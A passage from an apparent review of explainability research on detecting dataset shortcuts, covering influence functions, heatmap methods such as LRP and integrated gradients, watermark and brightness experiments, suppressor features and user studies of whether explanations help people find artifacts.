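Starting from a model's mistakes did reveal new artifacts. For tweets that a hate-speech classifier had mislabelled, training-feature attribution returned "@", "!", "white", "trash", "you" and "is". Masking "white" reversed 33.3% of predictions on tweets containing it and masking "!" reversed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. Reading the influential tweets had revealed nothing, but ordinary highlights on the misclassified tweets had also found "@" and "you", so training-feature attribution had only a modest advantage here.

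### Do the scores predict the effect of retraining?

All of this depends on influence estimates being reasonably accurate. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a network that broke the convexity assumption, but that network had only 2,616 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison on larger networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained these networks with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss better behaved.

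For the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.87 for the small network, 0.51 for one with 44,000 parameters, and 0.22 for a 50-layer network. For an image with a median loss, the correlations were 0.82, 0.29 and 0.19. Without weight decay, the small network's correlation for the highest-loss image fell from 0.87 to 0.35. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images.

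The ImageNet result depends as much on retraining as on influence functions. When Basu and colleagues trained the network a little longer on the same data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, similarly concluded that the validation procedures may cause the apparent fragility.

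*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, from the linear approximation and from approximately inverting the Hessian, and both were small. The other three arise because retraining measures something different. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas influence functions start from the trained network. Damping also keeps the parameters close to their trained values, and influence estimates leave out the effect of further training on a network that had not converged.

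Bae and colleagues define the question that influence functions do answer by a new objective, whose solution they call the proximal Bregman response function. If θˢ are the parameters at the end of training, it minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where D measures how far each training prediction has moved. In other words, the network should fit z less well while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible. Influence estimates for digit classifiers followed this quantity far better than they followed retraining.

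| Network | Rank correlation with retraining from scratch | Rank correlation with the proximal response |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.76 |

The proximal response is arguably the better target for finding a shortcut in an existing model, since a retrained model may have learned something else. These figures are little help in deciding which examples to delete before retraining. Deleting many examples with the same artifact may still have a clear effect, as the loss of 11.62 points in inference suggests, but Bae and colleagues found that the linear approximation gets much worse as more examples are removed.

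### Data attribution for larger models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and adopted the proximal interpretation. Later results have been mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports poor performance in most of its tests. Its most basic objection is that the formula measures changes in parameters, which may not change the model's behavior. *f-INE* (2025) shows that shuffling the training data is enough to make the scores inconsistent for influence functions and two popular alternatives. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) says influence estimates for large language models are sometimes only weakly related to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

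Researchers have made more progress by differentiating through the whole training run instead of using the Hessian at the end. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that this approach doesn't require the model to have converged. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) made the calculation exact in *MAGIC*. Their method works backwards through every training step and adds up the effects of each example's weight on the final output. They also fix the starting parameters and data order, so the result applies to one particular model.

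When a random 1% of the training images were deleted, the method's predictions of a small image network's losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy fell as more data was deleted, and the method works only if small changes in the weights of examples have smooth effects on training. Each test prediction also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

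Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to explain many predictions. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, one backward pass can measure a weighted combination of predictions with no more computation than a single prediction takes. They choose a limited number of combinations and estimate every prediction's scores from them. So far they have tested this on a small image network and a language model with 92 million parameters.

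Another way to handle randomness is to treat each training run as one draw from a distribution. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) examines how changing the data would shift that distribution, and shows that influence functions approximate the answer under certain assumptions. This could suit developers who want to know whether a dataset tends to produce a shortcut, while the exact method suits those with one faulty model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) suggests that relying on one family of attribution methods may give an incomplete picture.

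An influence estimate could predict losses after random deletions of training examples almost perfectly, even if its ten top-ranked examples had nothing in common that a developer would recognise.

### Patterns that no single word carries

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples have the property the model learned from them. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern. They kept the test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences showed the pattern.

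With the best of three Hessian approximations, the share was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". It reached at most 51% for the word order of questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search scored 100% on reflexives. Many of the other influential sentences had a related cue, as when "the boy hurt his knee" supports "the boy hurt himself". A reader could easily mistake such a partial cue for the pattern itself.

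These figures come from ranking sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on an incorrect version of it. For reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking by the correct sentence alone wasn't enough. But a developer can write a suitable incorrect version only if they already know which pattern to vary.

Facts about two names, such as Paris and France, are the closest to a two-word cue. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of the ten most influential sentences contained both names and 66% contained just one, partly because sentences with one name are much more common and the scoring favoured very short sentences. Someone reading the list would still see one name alone far more often than the pair. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that depend on specific training examples, and left those that emerge from interactions between examples to future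 work.

People can sometimes spot a wider pattern by reading influential examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked at mistakes on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and noticed that the influential examples often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" They then changed these questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer, but only 23% of the model's answers changed. The form of the question doesn't correlate with either answer, so it isn't a dataset artifact by their definition. Still, counting how often words appear with each label would not have revealed this failure, which they found by guessing a pattern from the examples and testing it.

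Guessing is harder when the label is 1 only if exactly one of two words, A and B, is present. Suppose a model has memorised the four possible cases separately, so that training examples of one kind don't affect its answers on the others. For an input with A alone, all the influential examples contain A, lack B and have label 1. A reader would naturally conclude that A signals label 1, although half of all the examples with A have label 0. Highlighting words in the training examples would reinforce the mistake, because it can mark A but not the absence of B. To find the real rule, the reader would have to think to compare these examples with the influential ones for an input containing both words, which also contain A but have label 0.

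## Do highlights show what the model learned, or what stands out in the input?

A 2026 experiment suggests that heatmaps can mark a watermark about as strongly when the model has learned nothing from it as when the model relies on it. People usually conclude that a model relies on a known artifact if a heatmap marks it. They were right in the best-known case, which involved a similar mark, a copyright tag on photographs of horses.

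### The horse watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in several areas of an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network that had already been trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. They were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks the right images above the others, was 80% for the Fisher vector classifier and 82% for the neural network.

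To explain individual predictions, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the model's output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ and neuron i contributed zᵢⱼ to its input, then neuron i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Each step passes on all the relevance it receives, so the pixel scores add up to the output. If two neurons contribute 3 and −1 to a third neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. These shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel, so a variant called LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator. Another variant, LRP-αβ, divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. With the common settings α = 2 and β = −1, the two neurons receive 4 and −2.

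For one photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues searched the dataset and found similar tags, which the benchmark's creators had missed, on about a fifth of the horse images.

When they then cut the tag out of the image, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits show, independently of the heatmap, that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag.

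Other researchers have drawn the same conclusion from a heatmap alone. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a convolutional network trained on the same benchmark. An LRP heatmap gave high relevance to the watermark on a horse image, and the paper treats this as confirmation that the network used the watermark. That follows only if a network that ignored the watermark would have produced a different heatmap.

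### The 2026 retest

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a watermark, a pale, translucent logo with some text, appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help predict the label. The third had no watermark. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random initialisations.

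They measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

The networks trained on the first version scored 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks. Their score fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they had learned a shortcut. It fell only to 0.86 when no test image had a watermark, presumably because the watermark could no longer push cats above dogs. The networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

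Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and explained the predictions with five methods. These were integrated gradients, the two variants of LRP, deconvolution and Gradient SHAP. Deconvolution resembles the gradient but blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network, and Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values with gradients. They did not test LIME or the plain gradient.

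The ratio for each heatmap is the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area divided by the average importance of all the pixels in the image. A ratio of 1 means the pixels in that area are as important, on average, as those in the whole image. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means it receives about 24% of the total importance. Without a watermark, the average ratio was between 1.0 and 1.2. The table shows the ratio for test images with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs.

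| Method | Trained with the watermark mostly on dogs | Trained with it equally on both | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The edge detector is a Laplace filter, which adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero in a uniform area and large at a sharp edge. The filter does not use the model, yet it marked the watermark about as strongly as most explanations of the balanced networks did.

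Clark and colleagues used R² to measure how much of the variation in the scores each factor accounted for. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or noise in training accounted for only 2% or 3%. When they included the networks that had never seen a watermark, training accounted for 8% to 31%. But the watermark's importance scores were highest for these networks, although they could not have learned a shortcut from it. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

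### Brightness instead of a watermark

In a second experiment, the artifact was brightness, which has no specific location in an image. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each pixel's hue, lightness and saturation separately. In one version of the dataset, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In a balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened a quarter of each. The networks trained on the first version again learned a shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on the balanced version.

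They then measured how much importance each method gave to lightness compared with the average of all three channels. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, no matter how they had trained the network. A shortcut can't easily explain this, because dark images were as informative as bright ones.

Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright images, but only for networks that had learned the shortcut. A developer would want this behavior, though the effect was small.

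### Does the heatmap ignore the model?

Clark and colleagues conclude that importance scores mainly reflect how much something stands out in the test image. Their results show that a highlight on a watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut. Their broader claim, that the heatmaps are largely independent of the model, is less certain.

The 3% figure probably understates the effect of training, because it pools images with and without the watermark. For watermarked images alone, the published means and standard errors imply that training accounts for about 11% of the variation with integrated gradients and 20% with LRP-αβ. If a heatmap from the shortcut networks were paired at random with one from the balanced networks, the shortcut heatmap would give the watermark more importance about 70% of the time with integrated gradients and 76% with LRP-αβ, compared with 50% by chance. This difference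 would be of little use to a developer with only one network, who would have no other heatmaps for comparison.

Clark and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score, which removes the distinction between evidence for and against "dog". In a network that uses the watermark as a clue, the watermark should consistently count as evidence for "dog", while there is no reason to expect this in a balanced network. Signed scores might therefore have separated the networks better.

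For some methods, the result also depends on how the images are encoded. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, the networks performed just as well, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance than when there was no watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for networks that had seen watermarks in training. This is probably because these methods give little or no importance to features with values close to zero, and the reversal brought the pale watermark's values close to zero. Part of the apparent preference for striking features therefore comes from the choice of baseline, which users can change. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark after the reversal.

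A highlight can also be faithful without indicating a shortcut. The watermark was up to 80% opaque and could hide part of an animal, so it could affect a network that had learned nothing from it. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one. Clark and colleagues measured this overall effect but not the watermark's effect on individual predictions, so we can't tell how much of the importance assigned to it reflected a real effect on those predictions.

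Two results from 2019 are also hard to explain by salience alone. The neural network's heatmap did not mark the tag on the horse photograph, although the tag was as visible in its input as in the Fisher vector classifier's. The two heatmaps aren't strictly comparable, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two models. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for boats gave strong positive scores to the water and often negative scores to the boats in front of it, though a boat usually stands out more than water. That classifier did seem to identify boats by the water, since it labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane.

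### Suppressors

A model may also need a feature that carries no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a simple example with two features:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Let s be the label, either 1 or −1, and let d be random noise unrelated to it. The feature x₁ could be the brightness of a pixel on an object, which depends on both the object (s) and the lighting (d). The feature x₂ could be the brightness of a background pixel, which depends only on the lighting.

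x₂ alone is useless for predicting the label. The sign of x₁ gives the right label about 63% of the time if the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 is always right. The best model has to give x₂ as much weight as x₁.

If s = 1 and d = 3, the features are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The gradient scores them 1 and −1. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero score them 4 and −3, as does LIME if it hides a feature by setting it to zero. These scores are faithful, because hiding x₂ would change the output from 1 to 4. But x₂ isn't a dataset artifact, because an artifact has to correlate with the label and x₂ doesn't. A developer who removed x₂ as an artifact would cut the model's accuracy from 100% to about 63%.

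A watermark can also be a suppressor. If it covers part of a dog, a network may need to detect the watermark to work out what is underneath. Clark and colleagues expected this to raise the watermark's importance in the balanced networks, but its importance was lower there than in the networks trained without watermarks. Suppression therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of their results.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, argue in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) that current explanation methods are unfit for quality control of machine learning. In Clark and colleagues' summary of the argument, developers of these methods rarely define the question an explanation should answer, so nobody can prove an answer wrong. Clark and colleagues themselves call a feature important only if it is statistically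 associated with the label.

Defenders of feature attribution can reply that this changes the question, because an explanation of what influenced a prediction should include x₂. Someone looking for artifacts also needs to know whether the feature predicts the label, which they can check by counting how often the two occur together in the training data.

Like the single-word test of Gardner and colleagues, the association test would flag neither word of a shortcut that depends on exactly one of the two being present.

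### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues propose a correction called PatternLocal, which works in three steps.

1. Explain the prediction with LIME or a similar method, which gives a linear formula with weights w.
2. Take the training examples, give more weight to those that resemble the input, and compute the formula's output ỹ = w · x for each.
3. Replace each feature's weight with aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ), which measures how strongly the feature varies with the formula's output. The constant λ keeps the result stable when there are few similar examples.

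In the two-feature example, the weights are 1 and −1, so ỹ = s. Only the first feature varies with s. With λ = 0, the corrected scores are 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, which is the suppressor.

PatternLocal compares features with the formula's output rather than with the true label, so it still describes the model. It can also give a high score to a feature that matters only in combination with another. Gjølbye and colleagues show this with x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so it solves the task. Its gradient with respect to the suppressor x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is usually not zero, but PatternLocal reduces x₃'s score to zero.

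The proof for PatternLocal uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so it needs a fairly wide neighbourhood around the input. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples vary about equally in every direction, so the features are almost uncorrelated. PatternLocal then returns nearly the original weights, including the weight on the suppressor.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on two sets of artificial images in which they knew the informative pixels. The first was the benchmark from *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024), which had found that popular methods often failed to beat random scores or edge detectors. Its images contain simple shapes on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels similar, which turns background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly did best when the label depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes could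 move and rotate on smoothed noise, edge detectors did as well or better.

The second set consisted of brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives two measures, and lower is better for both. Distance is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest distance between two pixels. Misplaced importance is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions.

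| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, only scores above 0.9 | Misplaced importance, all regions | Misplaced importance, only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

These figures don't support Gjølbye and colleagues' conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both sets. With all regions counted, it was barely better than LIME and worse than both integrated gradients and the edge detector. It had the smallest distance only for regions with very high scores, and even then 83% of its importance fell outside the lesions. Integrated gradients misplaced less importance on average, although its results varied widely between scans.

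The settings of PatternLocal and several of its competitors were tuned on images for which the right answer was known, and a developer looking for an unknown artifact has no such images. PatternLocal also needs training data in which each feature means the same thing across examples. This is realistic for aligned medical scans but much less so for ordinary photographs.

### Randomising the model

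In 2018, four years before their experiments with hospital tags, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

Researchers still use this check. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applies it to a network that recognises hand signs, with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's later layers to highlight the broad image areas that support a class. The heatmaps were sharply localised for the trained network but not for the randomised one, so the paper concludes that the localisation comes from the learned weights rather than edges in the image.

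Passing the weight-randomisation test rules out a pure edge detector, but little else. A method that turned the weights into random noise would pass, because new weights would produce new noise. An accurate method can also fail, because even random filters can respond strongly to edges, so its heatmap of a randomised network may still show the object's outline.

The check also no longer separates methods well. In *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers, randomising the weights substantially changed the heatmaps of every method tested. But one of those methods, Layer-CAM, produced similar heatmaps whichever class it was explaining, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with less than 0.06 for the paper's own method.

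*READ* also shows how a method can seem accurate for the wrong reason. One of its controls always highlights the centre of the frame, without using the video or the model. It still located the labelled objects fairly well, because people tend to centre what they film.

The watermark experiment is a harder test than the randomisation check because all its networks have learned the task. They differ in whether the watermark was a useful clue in training, which is what a developer needs to see. A method could pass the randomisation check easily and still fail to show this difference.

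### A highlight as a hypothesis

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Clark and colleagues. The best defence of heatmaps is probably to treat the highlight as a hypothesis and test it by editing the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did in 2019. If removing the tag changes the prediction and adding it to a car image makes the model classify the car as a horse, it no longer matters why the heatmap marked the tag. When a heatmap reveals the wrong features, *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), an earlier comparison of the two kinds of model, recommends choosing another model or extending the dataset so that the artifact no longer helps.

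The edits also need controls. A watermark pasted over a cat's face might change the prediction by hiding the face. A developer could instead paste it onto an empty part of the image and compare its effect with that of a different logo of the same size and brightness. If only the original watermark pushes predictions towards "dog", its visibility can't be the reason.

Testing removes false leads, but it doesn't help with artifacts the heatmap didn't highlight. If heatmaps favour whatever stands out, developers will mostly test logos and tags. Clark and colleagues warn that the same bias could make medical heatmaps look more accurate than they are, because lesions and cancer cells often contrast with the surrounding tissue, and false alarms are a further problem in medicine.

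People at first overlooked a duller artifact in the horse benchmark. The neural network expected square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue strips, and the network learned to use them. Nobody noticed this when inspecting the heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye. It was found only when a program grouped similar heatmaps together, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. The heatmaps had therefore contained evidence of a shortcut that didn't stand out in the images.

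There is also some evidence that explanations help developers repair models. Delzer and Bender compared several ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, and explanation-based methods generally worked better than the others. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates edited images that change the model's prediction, rather than heatmaps, and adds these images to the training data to break the link between the artifact and the label.

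## Can people find an artifact that nobody has told them about?

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier with a shortcut to test whether LIME helps people notice it. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained the simple classifier on features from an existing image network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

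The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

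At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing the explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

The change is large, but the study had no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the photographs again, since both mistakes were clues to it. The students also didn't judge a reliable classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have lowered their trust in that too. Snow is also an especially easy artifact to discover, because it occupies a distinct part of the picture and everyone can name it.

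People with no training in machine learning have found artifacts in text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations of two classifiers that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. One was trained on the original messages. The other was trained on a version with many of the misleading words removed, and it was more accurate on new web pages (69.0% against 57.3%) but less accurate on the original test set (88.6% against 94.0%). Most workers picked the classifier that did better on the web pages. Other workers saw explanations of only the worse classifier and marked words for deletion. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages. However, a word like "Posting" is easy to recognize as an artifact once it is highlighted, because it obviously has nothing to do with religion.

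*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) again used wolves and huskies, but with a stricter measure of how well people could predict the model's decisions after studying its explanations. Three methods beat the baseline: Grad-CAM, occlusion (which covers parts of the image) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image). None of the methods tested helped people understand a network's failures on ImageNet.

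### Planted backgrounds, tags and blur

People can make the wrong decision even when the highlight is correct. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images in which they had placed birds against a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. Most of the 15 explanation methods they tried, including LIME, marked the background.

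They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. For a sound classifier, the median ratings were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a classifier that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3 respectively. Most participants noticed that the highlights were not where they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

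Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted three signals (a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each signal marked only one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. They sorted the networks into reliant and normal ones by a spurious score, the share of clean images whose predicted class changed to the signal's class when they added the signal.

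They compared heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. Each range in the table covers all three kinds of image. "Gradient methods" are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

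| Heatmaps compared | Good result | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on an image with the signal, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal | High | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Reliant and normal networks on clean images | Low | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
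| Reliant and normal networks on images with the signal | Low | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| Normal network on an image with the signal, and the ideal heatmap | Low | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | not reported | not reported |

The methods usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, and the results for stripes were similar. They didn't reliably highlight the blur, even in images that contained it.

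The heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal heatmap slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, heatmaps also marked a watermark that the networks had not learned to use.

Influence functions retrieved more training images with the signal when the network relied on it, but only if the developer had chosen to explain an image that contained the signal.

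### Do the similarity scores support the conclusion?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations are ineffective for detecting an artifact that the developer doesn't already suspect. For this case, they measure how similar the two networks' heatmaps of clean images are. High similarity would support the conclusion, because the faulty network's heatmaps would then look normal.

Guided backpropagation fits this description. But on the tag, the other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the study's scale, or very close to it. Taken literally, these scores mean the faulty network's heatmaps looked quite different from the normal network's, as a developer would hope.

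However, the low scores don't show whether the heatmaps would have helped. Two normal networks that started from different random parameters might produce heatmaps that differ just as much. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind but did not report a comparison between the normal ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the shortcut. A developer also wouldn't normally have a second network to compare against.

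Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, did compare two clean networks. They planted four shortcuts in chest X-rays: specks of dust, a slight change in overall colour, a lens effect around the border, and a faint pattern like that of a faulty camera sensor. Each one lowered accuracy on clean test images from about 94% to 34–36%, close to guessing among three classes. The table shows how far each network's heatmaps were from those of a clean network. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

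| Method | Second clean network | Dust | Colour | Lens | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 9.7 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The colour and lens shortcuts ruined the network as thoroughly as the sensor pattern did, but they changed the heatmaps little more than retraining on clean data did. The sensor pattern clearly changed the heatmaps of every method except the plain gradient. Müller and colleagues write in their abstract that even simple shortcuts are difficult to detect and in their conclusion that explanation methods can indicate shortcuts, and each statement is true of some of the shortcuts they tested.

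### A classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly to the 2022 study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They object that the study's measures use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training examples, so they can't show which kind of explanation works best. They also argue that the scores are hard to interpret even for heatmaps alone.

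To demonstrate this, they made artificial heatmaps for a task with hearts, ovals and a planted stripe. The ideal heatmaps marked the stripe for a network that relied on it and the shape for a normal network. Other heatmaps were pure noise. On the measure for known artifacts, the noise scored 0.965, nearly as high as the ideal heatmaps, which scored 1.000. On clean images, the two networks' ideal heatmaps had a similarity (SSIM) of 0.991, even though many of them marked different places. The similarity was probably so high because both sets of heatmaps were mostly blank, and SSIM treats two blank areas as a perfect match.

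An SSIM score therefore depends heavily on what the heatmaps look like in general. The rule of thumb by which scores of 0.32 to 0.42 count as weak may not apply to every kind of heatmap, which also weakens the case for seeing those scores as encouraging.

Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test, in which a classifier looks at one explanation and decides whether it came from a reliant or a normal network. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. For each artifact, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks from different random starting points. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. To succeed, the classifier had to find a difference that was consistent across training runs, which a comparison of two networks can't establish.

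Cardozo and colleagues used two sets of computer-generated images of simple shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the artifact. Heatmaps from integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on the first set and 0.99 to 1.00 on the second. Instance attribution scored 0.80 to 0.89 on the first and 0.68 to 0.87 on the second, and a method that extracts concepts from the network scored 0.71 to 0.74 and 0.57 to 0.72. On the second set, the affected network could be identified from its heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the images were clean and came from classes that the artifact had never marked. They saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could have used to identify it.

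So the explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that people don't see. But the classifier learned from 140 networks whose status was known and was then tested on the same artifact. A developer with a single suspect network can't train such a classifier, and Cardozo and colleagues did not test whether one trained on stripes would recognise a network that relied on a square.

### Two hundred people rate a classifier

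The better evidence in the 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues comes from an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely not ready for deployment) to 5 (definitely ready). They saw the predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad, influential training examples, or TCAV.

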